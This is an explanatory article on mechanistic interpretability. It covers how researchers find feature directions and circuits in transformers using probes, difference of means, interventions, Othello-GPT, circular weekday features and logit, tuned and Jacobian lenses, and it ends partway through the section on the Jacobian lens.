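# How mechanistic interpretability finds features and circuits in neural networks

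## Background: activations, neurons, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, fixed after training) until the outputs are good. They specify how the network learns, but they don't write the algorithm it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

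Researchers try to recover that algorithm from the weights and activations. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes at one place while it processes an input, so activations change with the input while the weights stay the same. Most of the work is finding where the activations represent a given concept, separating concepts that share the same neurons, and tracing how concepts combine into an answer.

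### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

The transformer is the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it produces a logit, which is a score for how likely that token is to come next.

The first step is a table lookup. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the embedding, and the network starts with one such vector at each position in the text. Every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but its arithmetic is simple:

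final vector = embedding + everything the attention heads added + everything the MLPs added

No layer overwrites the stream. A layer can delete information only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The additive form is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of dissection, since a researcher can take the final vector and work out how much of it came from each component. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights.)

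The last step, the unembedding, compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the result of each comparison is that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers between the first step and the last. It can use only the current token, so the best it can do is predict what usually follows that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any better prediction has to come from the layers, each of which has two parts.

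Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, so scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. The head then averages the values, weighted by these proportions, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. A layer runs many heads in parallel, each in a comparatively small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

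The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It has a hidden layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the residual stream by its input weights, sums the products, adds a constant and, in the classic design, replaces a negative result with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its fixed output vector, scaled by this activation, to the residual stream.

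MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues made much less progress with them than with attention heads, and mostly studied small models without MLPs.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, use a sentence about Michael Jordan to illustrate the different roles of attention and MLP layers. Attention connects the word "plays" to the word "Jordan", and the MLP layers can combine a representation of Michael Jordan with a representation of sport into something like "discussion about basketball". The logit for "basketball" should then rise. This is a teaching example that nobody measured, but it gives a fair idea of what an explanation in this field looks like.

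### Directions and dot products

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and their activations on some input are 3 and 1. The pair (3, 1) is a vector. It can be drawn on graph paper as an arrow from the origin to the point three steps right and one step up.

A direction is an arrow for which only the heading matters, so it is convenient to give it length 1. The arrow (0.6, 0.8) qualifies, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. To read the activation (3, 1) along this direction, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products:

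3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

This is the dot product, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. An activation at right angles to the direction would give 0, and one pointing the opposite way would give a negative number. The logits described above are dot products too, and so are the scores inside an attention head, up to a scaling factor.

A single neuron is also a direction. Projecting the activations (3, 1) onto the direction (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's activation. Looking for concepts in directions therefore still includes every individual neuron, and adds all the mixtures of neurons that a single-neuron search would miss.

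Researchers can use the same arithmetic to change an activation. Adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (3, 1) gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the reading along that direction by 2, from 2.6 to 4.6. This is called steering. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from (3, 1) gives (1.44, −1.08), and the reading falls to 0. This is one form of ablation, which means removing a component or a direction to see what changes.

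Ablating a direction leaves activations along perpendicular directions unchanged, but it alters activations along directions that overlap with it. The first neuron's activation dropped from 3 to 1.44 because that neuron's direction overlaps with the ablated one. In a real network, many meaningful directions may overlap slightly, so removing one concept can disturb others.

### Features, circuits and the claims of 2020

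A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, such as a curve in an image or a text being in French. A feature direction is a vector in activation space, and activations farther along it represent more of the feature. The two terms have different meanings because a network could represent a feature in some way other than as a direction.

Researchers define "feature" in different ways. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which in practice means a neuron or a direction. Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and also causally affects what the model does with that concept. Much of what researchers have called features meets only the first of these two conditions.

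A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. In a graph of a circuit, the nodes are neurons, attention heads, MLPs or features, and the edges are the connections through which one node affects another.

*Zoom In* set much of the agenda for this work. Olah and colleagues were studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and they made three general claims about neural networks:

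1. Features are the basic units of a network, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand those circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims "deliberately speculative" and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

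Their evidence for the first two came from cases like the curve detectors, neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, learned in training, links an early curve detector to a later, more sophisticated one. When both have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. So the later neuron adds up evidence for small pieces of curve that lie along one larger curve, and subtracts evidence for pieces that bend the opposite way.

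Olah and colleagues admitted that their evidence for the third claim, universality, was only "anecdotal". They had noticed a couple of simple visual features, including curve detectors, in several image networks. Sawant and Krejčí write that without universality the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network might have its own procedure for the same task. Olah and colleagues thought the consequences would be milder, and that researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models. The milder view seems right, because an explanation of one widely used model is useful even if it fits no other, though researchers would have to redo the work for each new model.

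Later work has weakened the first claim. Barez and colleagues review several representations that single directions describe poorly, and conclude that linear directions are a "useful approximation" in some settings but not a universal law.

The practical difficulty with the programme was choosing the nodes of a circuit, and neurons were the first candidates. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect that choice with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the individual nerve cell as the unit of the nervous system. There was also a technical reason to start with neurons. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special in a way that the coordinates of the residual stream are not. Rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it,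 would not change the model's behaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect the stream's 17th coordinate, for example, to mean anything.

But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one at a time. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

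A neuron might respond to a mix of features because each feature is a direction in activation space that combines several neurons. Networks may represent features this way because they have more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. If features are directions, they would be cleaner units to study than neurons, and finding circuits would start with finding those features.

### Reading an activation and changing it

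Suppose a researcher finds a direction along which the activations have a high value whenever a statement is true and a low value whenever it is false. This correlation shows that the information is present in the activations, but the rest of the network may never use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Steering and ablation are two ways to do this. A third is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the network with the activation from a different run.

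Sharkey and colleagues hold that researchers should use probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from activations, only to generate hypotheses, and that confirming a hypothesis takes further work such as interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the usual mistake as showing that a concept can be decoded from activations and then treating this as proof of a way to control the model.

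The two kinds of evidence can disagree in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes experiments on vision transformers, which take pieces of an image as their tokens, in which the models count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

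*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a more extreme case in language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy, but an intervention at a single position transferred the task to another prompt 0% of the time. Noise at any single example position also did no harm, and the transfer worked only when the intervention covered nearly all the positions. The model probably holds the information in many places at once, so a failed intervention at one of them does not prove that the model does not use the information.

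In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's answers. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, and split the activations it reads into thousands of directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for that purpose. They then ablated different groups of these directions while the model, instructed to answer wrongly, labelled statements True or False. Removing directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random directions flipped 1%.

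The order is probably more reliable than the sizes. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the directions on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 from False to True, so the ablation pushed the model towards the word "False" and did not make it more accurate.

Interventions also have limits. Patching can show that an activation matters without showing what information it carries. A crude enough change will break the model, and the altered output then provides no evidence about the concept, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still gave valid answers. A direction that changes the model's behavior may also be only part of how the model represents a concept. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a researcher may find a direction that makes a model more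 or less likely to refuse requests, but the model could also represent refusal in other places and forms.

People want explanations of this kind because behavioural tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Sharkey and colleagues hope that understanding the mechanism will let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, correct them more precisely, predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, and learn things about the world that the systems have discovered and people have not.

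## Finding the direction of a known concept from labelled examples

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for needs little more than a set of labelled texts to find a direction for it. Some of the texts should contain the concept and others should not, and the two groups should otherwise be as similar as possible. The researcher runs the model on each text and records one activation vector, always at the same layer and position (for example, the residual stream after layer 15 at the full stop that ends the sentence). The difference between the two groups' mean vectors is a candidate direction for the concept.

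Suppose the layer has only two dimensions. The mean for texts with the concept is (3, 2), and the mean for texts without it is (1, 1). The difference of means is

v = (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1)

To classify a new activation, the researcher takes its dot product with v and compares the result with the score of the midpoint between the two means. The midpoint, (2, 1.5), scores 5.5. The activation (2, 2) scores 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6, which is just above 5.5, so it is classified as having the concept. The researcher then has to check the rule on texts that weren't used to compute the means, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two small groups by chance.

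The same vector can be used to intervene. Adding v to (1, 1) gives (3, 2), which turns the average example without the concept into the average example with it. To project v out of an activation, one subtracts the part that lies along v. For (2, 2), that part is the score, 6, divided by the squared length of v, 5, times v itself:

(2, 2) − 6/5 × (2, 1) = (−0.4, 0.8)

The result scores 0, which isn't necessarily neutral. The average text without the concept scores 3, so projection has pushed the activation past a typical negative example. If that matters, a researcher can instead subtract 0.1 × v from (2, 2), which gives (1.8, 1.9) and moves the activation to the midpoint's score of 5.5.

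### Difference of means and logistic regression

The main alternative is to train a linear probe, usually by logistic regression. The probe computes σ(w · x + b), where x is the activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to bring the output close to 1 for examples with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The trained w is another candidate direction.

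Logistic regression is often the better classifier, but its weight vector w can be a worse guess at how the model represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, using a case that can be put into numbers. Suppose truth moves activations along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature that varies a lot between statements moves them along (1, 1). If t is the amount of the unrelated feature, true statements have activations (1 + t, t) and false ones (−1 + t, t).

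Suppose a true statement's activation is (t + 1, t) and a false statement's is (t − 1, t), where t measures some other property of the statement. If t has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. It classifies badly, though, because a false statement with t = 3 scores higher than a true one with t = 0. Logistic regression will end up near (1, −1), which classifies perfectly because the first coordinate minus the second is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. But adding (1, −1) to a false statement's activation lowers t by one as well as changing the statement from false to true.

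Marks and Tegmark compared the two methods on LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, using simple statements about the locations of cities ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers. They first used activation patching to choose which activations to use. They took a prompt asking whether Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how this changed the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE". Activations at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation mark, had a large effect, so they took their directions from there.

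The directions transferred surprisingly well between topics. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the truth probes had only learned to recognise probable text. They trained other probes on text that makes no factual claim and ends in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which probable statements are often false, such as negated statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. So probability alone doesn't explain the truth probes' performance.

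For the intervention, they scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true statements. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or labelled true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labelled false ones.

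| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
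| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the difference of means was far more effective than logistic regression, even though both classified the test statements about equally well. In the larger model, its advantage was smaller, and logistic regression did slightly better at turning true statements into false ones.

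In the last row of the table, a direction from text unrelated to truth had an effect of 0.70, which Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain. They suspect it worked because truth and probability are strongly correlated (r = 0.95) in the statements about Spanish words. If so, even a large effect doesn't prove that a direction represents the concept in its label. They also acknowledge that statements this simple can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

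The choice of examples matters as much as the method. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two kinds shared one direction. A researcher who had used only "larger than" statements on the smaller model would have found a direction that misclassified "smaller than" statements. Including statements and their opposites reduces this problem, because other features that correlate with truth in one half of the data then correlate with falsehood in the other.

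Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the difference of means for character traits such as sycophancy, and called the results persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, from which it produces two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts one mean from the other. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations as it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, without any retraining. This could help when fine-tuning a model for one purpose has also changed its character. Developers can also monitor the model by measuring how far its activations extend along the vector. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality trait, and controlled several traits at once by combining them. As with truth directions,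 a persona vector will also contain anything else that consistently differs between the two groups.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods rely on the claim from *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, which is now usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Much of its appeal comes from the discovery in 2013 that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". Such regularities were never universal. Lee, Canby and colleagues recall in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

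Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had been using "linear representation" in at least three senses:

- **Subspace:** the differences between pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the concept.
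- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then prove that the senses are connected at the model's last layer, where the logit of a word is the dot product of a context vector λ and that word's vector γ. The odds of "queen" against "king" depend only on the difference between the two logits:

λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

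If the differences for all such pairs are parallel, one direction predicts the outcome for every pair, up to a scaling factor. A linear probe needs such a direction, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. In *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park, Choe and Veitch estimate this direction by averaging the differences over many word pairs, which is again a difference of means.

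Intervening on gender requires a vector to add to the context vector. This vector should have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Adding it raises the odds of "queen" against "king" but leaves the odds of "queen" against the French "reine" unchanged. In general, this vector isn't the same as the one used for measurement.

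Training doesn't determine the angles between directions. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector. Every logit stays the same, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But the word directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3 rather than 0. Park and colleagues therefore define a "causal inner product", which measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Under this inner product, the measurement direction and the intervention direction are the same.

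Gender has two contrasting values, but many concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to these concepts and represent categories as polytopes, which generalize polygons to higher dimensions. They estimated representations for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and report that the geometry, including its right angles, matched the theory. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Lee and colleagues add that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway. The right angles are therefore weak evidence for the theory.

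It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to ordinary practice. As Lee and colleagues stress, they cover only the last layer, and researchers usually look for concepts in the middle of the network. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), the main theoretical account of why linear directions arise, has the same limit. It proves, for a simplified model of language, that these directions are a by-product of learning next-token probabilities and don't depend on a particular architecture. Support for the hypothesis in the middle layers has to come from experiments.

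### Othello-GPT

For about a year, one of the best-known experiments, on the game Othello, seemed to count against the hypothesis. Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board, in which a player captures the opponent's discs by enclosing a row of them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. The network, Othello-GPT, had no information about the board or the rules, only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc.

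After training, only 0.01% of Othello-GPT's top predictions were illegal moves, against 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than probes on a network with random weights (about 27%). But a probe with a hidden layer, which can compute non-linear functions of the activations, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in a non-linear way.

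*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with about 75% for black and white.

The labels make such a difference because a linear probe can't multiply one part of an activation by another. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when c × p = 1. If the network stores this product along a direction, recovering the colour requires multiplying by p again. The same value along that direction means black on half of the moves and white on the other half, so a linear probe for colour finds nothing consistent. It can still detect empty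 squares, which don't depend on whose turn it is.

To find out whether the network uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues tried to change the colour of one disc in each of 1,000 positions by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations until the non-linear probe gives the desired answer, left 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' interventions also worked on boards that no legal game could reach.

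The network's internal board only partly explains its play. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often available in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that when few squares are left, the network can find legal moves in a simpler way. Changing this internal board still changed its predictions in endgames, so it probably uses more than one method. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labels.

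Othello-GPT is usually presented as a success for the linear representation hypothesis, and the intervention results support the hypothesis. But the case also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. When a linear probe fails, the network may represent the concept non-linearly, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong concept, and we can't tell from the failure alone which is true.

### When a probe succeeds and the model does not use the information

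A successful probe can also mislead. It may find information that the network never uses, or detect something that merely correlates with the concept in the training examples, such as how probable the text is. A sufficiently powerful probe can also compute the answer from other information in the activations, even if the network never does.

Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 for probes of grammar, address this last possibility. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same activations. The probe can succeed only by memorising them. In an invented example, a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and the random labels with 70%, while a larger probe scores 97% and 95%. The larger probe's accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network,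 because that probe can memorise random labels almost as well. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech is more informative, because it is 27 points higher than its accuracy on the random labels.

Probing a network with random weights is a related check. In Othello-GPT, the non-linear probe's error was about 26% on the random network and 1.7% on the trained one, so the low error depended on what the network learned in training, not just on the probe's ability to work out the board from the list of moves.

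Neither check can replace an intervention, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) shows with smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A model with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of larger models. But when the researchers altered the model's internal representation of the board along the probe's directions, its moves didn't change to match. In a four-layer model, they did. The one-layer model computes something that correlates with the board but has no later layer to use it.

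### Weekdays and months on a circle

Some concepts can't be represented fully by a single direction, even with correct labels. Days of the week repeat, so a representation useful for calculating with them should place Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday. A circle does this if each day is 360/7 ≈ 51° further round than the last. Keeping only one direction loses information. For example, if Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the first axis.

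Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To separate real two-dimensional features from combinations of one-dimensional ones, they call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, can vary independently, so they are better described as two features. Breeds of dog could also be separate features, each with its own direction and only one active at a time. Real data never fits the definition perfectly, so they measure how close a feature comes. By these measures, the circles were among the top 30 of 1,000 candidates in GPT-2.

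To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10. GPT-2 also has the circles, so they are another representation that a researcher can read but that the model doesn't seem to use, at least for this task.

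Engels and colleagues then intervened in the two larger models. They fitted a circle to the activations at the token for the day, replaced the position on the circle with that of a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

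They also reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cast doubt on this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved activations around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. They found similar shifts for the time of day, but these were at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation by similar amounts.

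Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation along the circle of weekdays towards the next or previous day. The hour it predicted barely changed. When they instead moved the activation along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that is perpendicular to the circle, the prediction shifted by one to two hours. This is fairly strong evidence that the model represents time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the weekdays. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations also formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

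So the days of the week are better described as seven points arranged in a circle than as a continuous ring. The arrangement is still two-dimensional, and the findings of Engels and colleagues about calculating with days remain valid. But it doesn't follow that every point on a curve drawn through the data represents something in the model.

### The curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters

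A quantity with many more values gives better evidence for a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to add up the token lengths since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well at every width.

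A linear probe can predict the character count well from a single direction even though the average activations for different counts lie on a curve, just as height alone tells you which step of a spiral staircase you are on. After the first layer, the probe's predictions explain 98.5% of the variance in the count. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation takes six dimensions.

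The curve makes sense as a compromise. On a straight line, the rest of the network could barely distinguish a count of 41 from 42, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Bending the line through a few dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and pushes distant ones apart. The bends also let the model compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product is large when the difference between count and width falls within a particular range. Together, several heads with different ranges give a good estimate of how many characters remain.

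Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses this curve. Removing the subspace that contains it made predictions substantially worse only when the next token was a line break. They then took a line with 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts, changing only the six dimensions of the subspace. This changed whether the model broke the line.

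Ten separate features could also describe the curved representation of counts, with each feature active over its own range and about two active at a time. Any method that assumes one direction per concept may therefore report a curve as a collection of unrelated pieces.

### Whether circles and curves refute the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features that a network uses are single directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The weekdays and the character count are counterexamples to the strong version. Others include a recurrent network (an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time) that represents a token's position by concentric layers. The weak version is certainly true, but as Lee and colleagues observe, hardly any result could falsify it.

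Engels and colleagues split the hypothesis differently, into the claim that each feature is one-dimensional and the claim that an activation is a sum of a small number of features. They reject only the first. The circles they found still lie in flat, two-dimensional subspaces, and an activation can still be a sum of contributions from many such subspaces. On this view, the results widen the hypothesis by allowing a feature to occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence in transformers, though many concepts will need only one dimension.

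Steering a model from one day to the next requires a rotation, because adding a fixed vector doesn't work for every day. The difference of means between Monday and Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) in the coordinates used above. Adding it to Monday gives Tuesday, but adding it to Tuesday gives (0.25, 1.56), which is well outside the circle and at an angle between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Widening the linear representation hypothesis also makes it less precise. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered equivalent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors from the claim that a linear probe can recover each feature, since either could be true without the other.

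Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linearity should specify the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the test data. For example, researchers found that two openly available language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, represent the relation between countries and their capitals linearly. They did not find a linear representation of the relation between companies and their chief executives, whose names appear together less often in text. Testing only capitals might have led someone to conclude that these models represent relations between names linearly in general.

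## Translating activations into words

To use a probe or a difference of means, a researcher has to choose a concept and collect examples of it. Researchers can skip both steps by using a language model's vocabulary as a list of candidate concepts. The unembedding stores a vector for each token in the vocabulary, so researchers can compare activations from the middle of the network with these vectors and read the best matches as words.

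### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The oldest method of this kind is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The tokens with the highest logits are the translation. This works fairly often, because much of what a middle layer has written to the residual stream is still there at the end.

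The logit lens works badly in early layers because later layers change which directions represent which concepts. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "legs" and (0, 1) for "spider", and a middle-layer activation is (3, 1). The logit lens gives "legs" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. If the remaining layers swap the two coordinates, the final vector is (1, 3), so the model ranks "spider" above "legs", the opposite of the logit lens's ranking.

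Nora Belrose and colleagues tried to correct this in 2023 with the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a linear map and a constant vector so that the translated activation would predict the model's final output as well as possible. The tuned lens is therefore good at guessing the output early, but this is a drawback for studying the steps before it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, so "Mars" is never its top guess. The logit lens gives "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments of words below layer 58.

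### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published an alternative called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures which tokens the model would become more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, if an activation changed very slightly.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h(final, t′) be the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of the second vector with respect to the first. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes as coordinate j of the earlier vector changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train networks, can compute the whole table. The lens is its average:

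J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The prompts were 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to the model's training data. The result is one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers actually stopped at the next-to-last layer, which gave slightly cleaner results.)

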